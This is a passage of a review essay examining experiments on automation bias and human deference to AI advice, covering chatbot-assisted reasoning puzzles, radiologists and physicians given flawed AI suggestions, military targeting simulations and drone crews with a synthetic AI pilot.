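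The accuracy results are much weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the paper's regressions as showing that recruiters made 72.3 per cent of decisions correctly without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker AI and 74.4 per cent with the stronger one. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, and notes that the instructions for the two AIs differed in several phrases besides the percentage. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

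Inattention also cannot explain why recruiters with the better AI did so badly. If they had copied it every time, they would have been right in 85 per cent of cases. They were right in only 74 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for people working alone. They must therefore have overruled the AI fairly often, and more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They did put in less effort, but they lost accuracy by trusting their own judgement over the AI's. An employer who wanted accurate decisions would have done better to let them defer to it completely.

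### Cognitive surrender to language models

Unlike the aids in the earlier experiments, a chatbot lets the person decide whether to consult it and gives reasons with its answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people use one on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

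In the first of three experiments, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. A third worked alone, and the others could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside the question. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation for each answer.

Participants consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people reach the same tempting wrong answer by themselves, and the experiment did not record what participants thought before they asked. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of puzzles correctly. Those with access to the assistant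 scored 71.0 per cent on puzzles where it was right and 31.5 per cent where it was wrong.

The 14-point loss from wrong advice is an average over all puzzles, including those on which participants never opened the chat. If those puzzles were unaffected, the loss on the rest was about 27 points. Wrong advice would then have prevented more than half of the correct answers participants would otherwise have given on the puzzles where they opened the chat, assuming those puzzles were of average difficulty for them.

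The term "surrender" may overstate how unreasonable this deference was. Counting both right and wrong advice, participants with the assistant scored about 51 per cent, five points higher than those without it. Copying an assistant that was right half the time was about as accurate as solving the puzzles oneself, and much less work. But the answers were easy to check. For example, adding the prices of a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat gives $1.20. Participants also became more confident than the help justified. Average confidence was 77 per cent with the assistant and 65 per cent without, and it did not fall reliably among people who had faced more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, in which even wrong advice made people less likely to admit ignorance, although they were rewarded for accuracy.

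Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested whether a time limit would increase deference. Of 485 participants, about half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. The limit lowered accuracy without the assistant from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. But people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers no more often under the limit (72.3 per cent of the time) than without it (74.6 per cent).

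People corrected the assistant less often under time pressure. In an analysis of all three experiments together, they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2 per cent of cases, about 12 points less than without time pressure. Cases where they rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. Some of these may not have been real rejections, since the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer. People also followed correct advice less often under the time limit, with the rate falling from 80.3 to 67.4 per cent, possibly because some read the answer but did not enter it in time. The experiment is better evidence that hurried people fail to correct the assistant's errors than that they defer to it more.

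In the third experiment, 450 people could earn money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the assistant, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, and they also followed its correct answers slightly more often. Because the payments and the feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The feedback, which the operator in the opening example lacked, let people discover that the assistant was often wrong.

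However, rewards and feedback did not remove the effect of bad advice. They raised accuracy by 15 points, to 45.5 per cent, when the assistant was wrong, and by 22 points, to 64.2 per cent, when people worked without it. People still scored about 19 points lower with wrong advice than they did alone. The figure for working alone is less precise than the others because it comes from a single puzzle per person.

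In the first experiment, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the later experiments, people who rarely opened the chat performed much like people who had no access to it. These differences support the part of Parasuraman and Manzey's model that concerns the individual, which had less support in older research. But participants rated their trust after using the assistant, so their ratings may partly reflect how they had just behaved.

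None of the three experiments recorded how participants read the assistant's explanations, so it is unclear whether those who followed a wrong answer skipped the puzzle or worked through a plausible explanation and found it convincing. A reminder to think harder might not help the second group much, because they would already have made an effort.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Students and online volunteers have little at stake in a puzzle, so it is useful to test professionals on work they know. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

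Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The radiologists had no second task and every image was in front of them, so attention to other work cannot explain the result. Part of the gap must come from the benefit of correct suggestions, but without unaided readings there is no way to tell how much. The difference between experience levels is more informative, because both groups did about equally well with good advice but the experienced radiologists were much better at resisting bad advice.

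*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of the same problem with a language model, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for one group and gave the other group error-free ones. About 70 per cent of physicians in both groups chose to consult the model.

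Physicians who saw the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that they averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who saw error-free advice, and that the errors affected only three of the six cases. If the whole 11.6-point gap came from those three, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower, and the difference was probably larger among the physicians who consulted the model.

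Both groups had AI, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. It does not show that they would have done better without AI. It also cannot show how much the 20-hour course helped, because every physician had taken it. Still, the course and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect them from its errors.

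## What soldiers do with AI advice in simulated targeting decisions

Experiments on military targeting have produced conflicting results on how people treat advice from AI. In a simulation of drone strikes, civilians reversed most of the decisions a robot disagreed with, although it disagreed at random. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system than when it came from a human officer. Among Australian cadets deciding whether to shoot, AI labels on the screen made no detectable difference, right or wrong.

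These experiments differ in who took part, what they could see and what the researchers counted as deference, so the results conflict less than they first appear to.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. West Point cadets later repeated its aircraft task. Respondents began with five practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. In most of the next ten rounds, they gave a first answer and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was wrong about half the time, whether the survey described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

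Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of rounds with advice. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the advice will contradict any respondent, regardless of skill, in about half of those rounds. If respondents rarely changed answers that matched the advice, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate both AI and their own understanding of it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted. They combined each respondent's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those near the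 middle and 16 per cent for those with the most.

The curve has the predicted shape, but switching includes following good advice as well as bad. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that experienced people rejected more wrong advice, more right advice, or both. The paper's appendix has better evidence. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Guessing and then switching without thinking would give a share of about 50 per cent, so the people with more background do seem to have been choosing when to switch. However, the high-background end of the curve is based on few respondents. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people got both questions about AI fully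 right.

The task was also too hard for most of the public. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, while guessing would have given them 2.5. A person who is guessing does no worse on average by following an adviser. The survey is therefore better suited to studying how people use advice on a task they can't do than whether they neglect evidence they could have used.

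Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as these civilians. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates were 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

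Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the extensively tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so heeding the description could not have improved their answers.

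### Does the West Point result show that deference can be trained away?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower error rate, though they say their data cannot prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them to work with AI tools. The cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background index, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. They were also more sceptical of AI's accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans (by 7 percentage points), while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

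The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students, so they differed from the civilians in many ways before any training began. The cadets attend an American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the statistical model does not adjust for country. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into general use. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft from a picture requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the identification, but the experiment measures willingness to accept an AI's advice, which three years of watching chatbots make mistakes could well have changed.

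Skill is another plausible explanation. Cadets did much better than civilians in the practice rounds, and people who can see the right answer have less reason to change it. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill poorly, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference in skill.

Two of the paper's results also count against the idea that AI training in particular made the difference. First, cadets changed their answers less often than civilians whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whereas training in the limits of AI should have had more effect when the adviser was an AI. Second, after controlling for whether participants were cadets or civilians, those with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice than those with less. The pattern looks more like general confidence in one's own answer, which might come from military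 training or from being good at the task.

Better evidence that people can be trained to defer less comes from a life-support simulation by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which people whose training had included failures of the aid checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. A similar test at West Point would give some cadets a course on AI errors before the aircraft task and the others the same course afterward. It should also include cases in which the AI gives no warning about a hostile aircraft, because the cadets' good result covers only commission errors.

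### Approving a strike

Respondents in the aircraft task identify an object, but people approving a strike also have to decide whether the likely harm is acceptable. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied such decisions in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, they rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

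*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarizes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

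The result is strong evidence against the common fear that soldiers will accept advice from a machine that they would question from a colleague. Shereshevsky points out that legal scholars often assume this without data from soldiers. The result is weaker evidence on whether soldiers scrutinize AI recommendations enough. If participants had approved 90 per cent of strikes based on officers' information and 80 per cent of those based on the AI's, they would have shown a clear preference for humans while still approving most of the strikes the AI proposed.

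The experiment also measured willingness to approve a strike, not whether approval was the right decision. Reluctance to act on the AI's information was algorithm aversion if that information was as good as the officers', but good judgement if it was worse. Even if hesitating is a mistake when a strike may kill many civilians, it is more consistent with the law of war than approving too readily.

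Shereshevsky says that more information eliminated the gap, while according to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader's comment on Schneier's post describes the added material as three points of source data for each strike, shown in the second experiment. If only that experiment included them, the effect of detail comes from comparing two experiments that may have differed in other ways. We also can't tell from a smaller gap whether people approved more of the AI's good targets or simply more of its targets.

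One possible reason collateral damage makes people warier of a machine is that they trust it on facts but not on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions, offers some support for this. Participants with the robot adviser often doubted that it understood right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, although few people would describe themselves that way. The explanation is still a conjecture for the Israeli results, since those participants may have demanded more certainty simply because more lives were at stake.

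Senior American officers express similar reservations. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, conducted in October 2023. The officers judged hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. The systems' features were varied at random to estimate how much each one mattered. Officers trusted a system more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members on the whole questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power.

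Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers have discerning opinions, but nobody in the survey received advice or had to act on it. People can follow a machine even when they underrate it, as Skitka's students did.

### Shooting or holding fire

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. They fired by clicking a mouse, and their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent. A third of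 the scenes had correct labels like those produced by object-recognition software, a third had wrong labels, and a third had none.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found no effect of the labels on the first 54 cadets. They suspected that the scenes were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage for the other 27. With clear footage, cadets made the right decision in 78.6 per cent of scenes with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. With blurred footage, the figures were 69.4, 66.7 and 72.2 per cent, so cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The report gives these figures as results for one of its two sets of scenes, but they average to the overall rates for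 both sets, so they almost certainly cover all the scenes.

A sample this small could easily have missed an effect that matters. Each label condition had about 216 decisions with clear footage and 108 with blurred. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the benefit of correct over wrong labels runs from about −5 to +11 percentage points with clear footage, and from −15 to +9 with blurred. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 11 points with clear footage or 17 with blurred. The researchers analysed each set of scenes separately, which made their own models even less sensitive. Wrong advice misled the West Point cadets in about 8 per cent of trials. If wrong labels had misled the Australians as often, this experiment might well have failed to detect it, especially with the blurred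 footage, where people had most reason to rely on the labels.

Half of the labels that cadets saw were wrong, so a cadet who realised this would have been right to ignore them all. Many told the researchers that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that poor labels did not badly mislead these cadets. It cannot show that they would ignore a good system, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future work use labels that are right 80 per cent of the time.

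In the briefing, researchers told the cadets about the limitations of AI target recognition and said that labels could be incorrect. Dobos and colleagues think this may also have led some cadets to disregard the labels entirely. That is plausible, but every cadet heard the warning, so the experiment cannot measure its effect.

Their other explanation is that people prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar tool. Most cadets felt they had made the right decision even when they had not, and the cadets were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

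The cadets' confidence was not always justified, because they often shot people who posed no threat. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets hesitated to fire, because they report accuracy of 96.1 per cent when the right decision was to hold fire and 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. Those figures contradict the report's statistical model, in which cadets were right about 94 per cent of the time when facing a rifle and about 32 per cent when facing a camera. The two sets of numbers agree only if 96.1 per cent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, cadets with clear footage were right in about 94 per cent of scenes with a weapon and 61 per cent of scenes without one.

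Most of the errors involved the camera, which had an unusual shape. A correct label could have prevented many of these shootings, but there is no evidence in the model that it did. Some scenes were simple, but the cadets misread others and could have used the help, so simplicity is a less convincing explanation for why the labels had no apparent effect.

### Following a robot that guessed

People deferred most in a task where they could not check their answers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people identify targets for simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant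 answered, a humanoid robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

The robot agreed with half of the participants' first answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of whether they were correct. When it agreed, participants kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and in 61.9 per cent their decision about whether to fire contradicted their first answer. Participants were right 72.1 per cent of the time at first, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed.

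These percentages suggest that participants abandoned roughly 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones, assuming their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. They had some sense of when they were mistaken, but not nearly enough to protect them from random advice.

They were also unsure of themselves. Their average confidence in a first answer was 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged 66 for answers they kept despite the robot's disagreement and 49 for those they reversed. Reversing did not raise their confidence, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced by it. Taking a second opinion when in doubt is sensible, and nobody told them how accurate they or the robot had been. Still, they underrated themselves at least as much as they overrated the robot, which had described itself as fallible and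 whose guesses were considerably less accurate than their own memories.

When the robot disagreed, people who had first identified an enemy were more likely to change their minds than people who had first identified civilians, so its disagreement was more likely to reverse a decision to kill than a decision to spare. People who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more often, which suggests that they were responding to its apparent competence and not merely being polite. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants trusted the most humanlike one slightly more than the least humanlike, and they again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

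Holbrook and colleagues wanted a decision that felt grave and that people had to make without knowing the truth. They did not design the task to resemble military target identification. They also included no human adviser for comparison. A confident stranger might have changed just as many minds, and in that case the experiment shows how people treat a second opinion but little about how they treat machines in particular.

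### Why the results differ

Four groups did tasks with a right answer, so their results can be compared. The rates of abandoned answers are estimates, and the unaided accuracy of the two groups in the aircraft task comes from the untimed practice rounds.

| | Matched civilians, aircraft task | West Point cadets, aircraft task | Australian cadets, filmed scenes | Participants in the drone-strike task |
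|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Picture, for 7 or 10 seconds | Picture, for 7 or 10 seconds | Film, for about 20 seconds | Memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds |
| Answered before seeing advice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Told about the adviser | Extensively tested or still in testing | Extensively tested or still in testing | Labels could be wrong | Robot was fallible |
| Right without advice | 52% | 77% | 78% clear, 67% blurred | 72% |
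| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | About 35% | About 10% | No detectable effect | About 53% |

Skill alone does not explain the last row. Unaided, people in the drone-strike task were right about as often as the cadets, but they deferred to the AI far more than either group of cadets did, and more than civilians who were close to guessing. Confidence fits the pattern better. The Australians could see the scene and felt certain even when they were wrong. The drone-strike participants had only a fading memory to rely on and doubted even their correct answers.

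The experiments also provide some evidence for this explanation. Less confident participants in the drone-strike task reversed their decisions more often. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect scores. Completely hiding one of the aircraft's features raised switching by three or four percentage points, although the harder rounds always came last and seem to have allowed less time. These findings are mostly correlations, and none of the experiments changed people's confidence directly while keeping the evidence the same, so the explanation is well supported but only partly tested.

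The aircraft task partly tested the effect of warnings by randomly varying how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. A better description raised switching by about two points in the nine-country sample, and by proportionally much more among the West Point cadets. A warning can therefore change behaviour, but people in the drone-strike task followed the robot even though it warned them that it could be wrong. Unlike them, the Australians could see some of the labels' mistakes for themselves. People may need both a warning and a visible error before they ignore a machine, but this is conjecture.

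Committing to an answer first may make people less willing to change it, but no experiment here compared people who did so with people who did not. Any such effect was too weak to stop the drone-strike participants, who gave way most often after answering first. The Australians saw the labels from the start, so nobody can tell which of their decisions a label changed, and small effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

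People can defer strongly to AI advice even without time pressure. Participants in the drone-strike task had unlimited time to deliberate, yet they deferred more than people who had only seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. None of the experiments varied the time limit separately from task difficulty, so they can't show whether a deadline would have made any of these groups defer more.

Several of the experiments varied the source of the advice to test directly whether people treat machines differently from human advisers. The results depended on the setting. In the nine-country survey, people switched their decisions most often for a well-tested human analyst, but among advisers still in testing they preferred the AI. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advice alike. The Israeli personnel preferred human officers, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.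 These results give little support to the idea that soldiers grant machines special authority. They are compatible with the drone-strike result, because people who follow a machine too readily may follow a human even more readily.

The effect of military experience on deference is the least certain. Civilians deferred most and military participants least, but only the West Point study gave both groups the same task, and it did not separate the effect of training from those of skill, selection or survey year. Soldiers have not been tested on the drone-strike task, nor civilians on the Australian one. The difference between a cadet who ignores a wrong label and a civilian who follows a robot's guess may therefore depend less on military experience than on whether the target was still on the screen.

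## How a capable AI pilot weakened coordination in drone crews

In the drone missions described earlier, researchers at Arizona State University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory had a computer program serve as the pilot, rather than just advise a person as the machine did in the targeting experiments. Crews with the program scored as well overall as crews with a novice human pilot, but they took longer over each target and their members volunteered less information.

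### One target photographed well and one badly

The crew members sit at separate consoles and communicate only by text chat. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets, which leaves about three and a half minutes for each. For every target, the crew should exchange messages in a fixed order: information from the navigator to the pilot, negotiation between the pilot and the photographer, and feedback from the photographer to the other two.

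Suppose the next target is H-area. Well before the aircraft arrives, the navigator sends the pilot one message with the target's name, speed and altitude restrictions, and effective radius (how close the aircraft must come). The photographer writes that the camera needs an altitude above 3,000 feet. The pilot climbs on the way and reports the new altitude, so the photographer can take the picture soon after the aircraft enters the radius. The photographer tells both teammates that the picture is good, and the pilot, who already has the next waypoint, turns towards it.

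The researchers score each target out of 1,000. They take off one point for every second the aircraft spends inside the radius and 200 points for a missed or bad photograph. If this crew needs 30 seconds, it scores 970.

Now suppose the pilot arrives at 2,500 feet and waits for someone to ask about it. The photographer has to ask for the altitude, read the answer, and then ask the pilot to climb. In an earlier comparison of voice and text chat, Cooke and colleagues found that people averaged 10.5 seconds to open a text message, and that crews with shorter delays scored higher. At that rate, these three messages would add about half a minute, excluding typing time. If the climb took another minute, the score would drop to about 880. If the aircraft left the radius before the photographer got the picture, the crew would lose 200 more points.

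Exchanges with the real program could be slower than this. Nancy Cooke's 2019 talk *Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* includes part of a chat log in which the program asked the navigator what came after a certain waypoint and waited 56 seconds for the answer. When it asked what came after the next one, it waited 140 seconds, during which the navigator sent a speed restriction missing from an earlier message. In this case the program was asking for information that the navigator had not sent unprompted.

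### What changed when a crew thought its pilot was a machine

The project's first experiment used the Wizard of Oz design described earlier to test the effect of belief in a synthetic pilot alone. All 20 crews had a human pilot, but half were told that the pilot was a synthetic agent.

Crews' beliefs about whether the pilot was human or synthetic had no detectable effect on mission scores, which averaged about 259 in crews that heard the pilot was human and 256 in the others, but they did change attitudes. Navigators and photographers who had heard that the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a teammate, were keener to work with it again, and reported less workload by the last mission.

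Their crews also made more suggestions, 696 in total compared with 511, and Cooke and colleagues think this shows a need to control the machine. The evidence for that is weak, because the overall difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.45) and only its pattern across the five missions came close to statistical significance.

A later summary, *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019), reports larger effects. It states that crews that believed in the synthetic pilot planned less, processed targets less efficiently and had more stable communication, though the project's final report found no significant difference on a measure closely related to communication stability.

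It is also unclear how many people believed that the pilot was synthetic. At the end, 90 per cent of the navigators and photographers who had been told this said they had at some time suspected that it was human. The question itself revealed the deception, so some of them may have said this only in hindsight. If many did realise during the missions that the pilot was human, the experiment understated the effect of believing it was synthetic.

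### Crews with a program as pilot

For the second experiment, the Air Force laboratory supplied a working synthetic pilot that it had built with ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory, attention and action. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could read and write chat messages and fly the simulated aircraft.

Thirty crews each flew five missions. Ten had the program as pilot, ten had a novice human, and ten had an expert, who was one of the experimenters. The expert followed a script for asking teammates for information at the right time and passing it on. The navigators and photographers were always novices. The table gives the averages from the final report.

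| | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Quality of teamwork, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |

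The mission score starts at 1,000 and falls with missed targets, time spent in warning or alarm states and, above all, a low rate of good photographs. Crews with the program scored 44 points higher on average than crews with a novice pilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.178 implies a 95 per cent interval from about 20 points worse to 110 points better. The program did not clearly harm the overall result, but ten crews in each group are too few to show that the two kinds of crew were equally good.

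The program also stopped communicating in four of its 50 missions, even though its teammates were sending clear and timely messages. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates, so the average of 293 describes missions in which the software worked. Even if those four missions had scored zero, the average would have been about 270, still above the novice crews' 249.

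Target processing efficiency, scored out of 1,000 for each target, was 46 points lower for the program's crews than for the novice crews. That gap is equivalent to 46 more seconds at every target, or one more missed or bad photograph at about every fourth target. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the published account of the experiment, also reports that the program's crews did as well as novice crews over a mission but were less efficient at each target.

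The researchers measured situation awareness by whether crews overcame "roadblocks", such as a new target added in the middle of a mission. Crews with an expert pilot had about four times the novice crews' odds of success, and about seven times the odds of crews with the AI pilot. These figures imply that crews with the AI pilot had about 40 per cent lower odds than novice crews, but that difference was not statistically significant.

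Replacing one of the three novices with an expert who asked and answered at the right times improved every measure of the crew's performance. Crews with an expert were also the only ones whose mission scores rose significantly with practice. Scores for crews with the AI pilot fell between the first mission and the last, although the three groups did not differ significantly in how their scores changed over time.

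### Did the program do its own job well?

The scores in the final report are limited evidence that the program, though a poor teammate, was an excellent pilot. The program averaged 889 points in 120 test runs, above the average of 767 for human pilots in the experiment. But its partners in the test runs were simple software agents, while the human pilots worked with people.

When working with people, the program scored lowest, averaging 608 compared with 765 for novice pilots and 854 for experts. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novices' and fell over successive missions, while the novices' scores rose.

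The pilot's score depends on information from teammates as well as flying skill. Pilots lose points for warnings and alarms, for visiting waypoints in the wrong order and for straying off course. A pilot who receives the next waypoint late, or misreads it, may fly the wrong route even while controlling the aircraft perfectly. The simple software agents presumably supplied the information in a form the program could use, and people often did not. The fall in score from 889 to 608 therefore reasonably suggests that the program's competence depended on its partners, but the report does not specify which penalties caused it.

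A buyer who tested the AI pilot with scripted partners would have found it better than most people, but in a human crew the same software was considerably worse than a beginner with a few hours of training.

### Why less information flowed

Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues (2016) note in *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* that earlier research found people in human teams perform better when they anticipate each other's needs. Human crews in the drone simulator normally develop this habit. In the first experiment, they gave more status updates and asked fewer questions about each other's status as the five missions progressed.

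The synthetic pilot could request information it lacked, but it had very little representation of its teammates' tasks, so it could not predict what they would need next. In the example above, a human pilot who knows that the photographer is waiting for 3,000 feet will report reaching it, but a program that treats altitude only as a number to keep within limits has nothing to trigger that report.

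Demir and colleagues argue that the pilot's communication habits then spread to the rest of the crew through entrainment, in which one member changes how the others communicate over time. When a pilot never sends information unprompted, the navigator and photographer have less to respond to and no examples of helpful messages to follow. A navigator may also learn that the program will ask for the next waypoint anyway, and so wait to be asked.

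The published counts do not establish that human crew members picked up the program's habit of communicating less. It is plausible that they did, and if so, an uncommunicative machine would do more damage than its own missing messages cause. Crews with the program sent 4.4 fewer status updates than crews with a novice pilot, but according to Cooke's talk, the program itself sent fewer updates than human pilots did, which could account for the whole gap. To show that the habit spread, the researchers would need to count only the messages from navigators and photographers and compare those counts from mission to mission.

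The instructions are another possible cause. People working with the AI pilot had a template for their messages, and the researchers advised them to send everything about a waypoint at once, in full sentences, without abbreviations. Crews with a novice human pilot could write as they liked. Someone who has to compose four or five careful sentences may send fewer casual updates, regardless of how the pilot behaves.

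According to the project's reports, the program's crews also pulled (requested) more information than they pushed (volunteered), while human crews did the reverse. The counts in the table don't fit this description. The program's crews sent about 2.6 status updates for each question about a teammate's status, while novice crews sent about 1.8, using the midpoint of their first and last missions. On these counts, the program's crews both pushed and pulled less than the novice crews. Other kinds of message may explain the different result in the project's full analysis.

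The program's crews did not ask fewer questions as the missions went on, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a lack of learning. But those crews asked only 5.5 questions in their first mission, fewer than novice crews asked in their last, so they had much less room to improve on this measure. The repeated requests are better evidence of a problem, since someone who asks for the same thing twice usually did not receive it the first time.

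Independent confirmation is scarce. A scoping review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, also attributes the weaker coordination of human-machine teams to the machine's lack of anticipation, but it appears to rely largely on similar drone experiments, so it adds little new evidence.

The expert crews best support the general idea that one member's communication affects everyone. Their navigators and photographers had no more experience than those in the other crews, yet the whole crew coordinated better. The expert directly prompted people for whatever was missing, which could explain the improvement without any subtle spread of habits.

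### Rigid and unstable communication

The researchers also measured the pattern of a crew's communication over time, mainly using determinism, the extent to which a crew repeats the same sequences of activity.

They divide a mission into minutes and record, for each member, whether that person or program sent a message in each minute. This gives 40 patterns of who was active and who was silent. They then compare every minute with every later one and mark a match whenever all three members were doing the same as before. If several matches follow one another in the same order, they form a diagonal line on a chart called a recurrence plot. Determinism is the share of all matches that belong to such lines:

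DET = Σ l × P(l), for l ≥ l_min, divided by Σ l × P(l), for l ≥ 1

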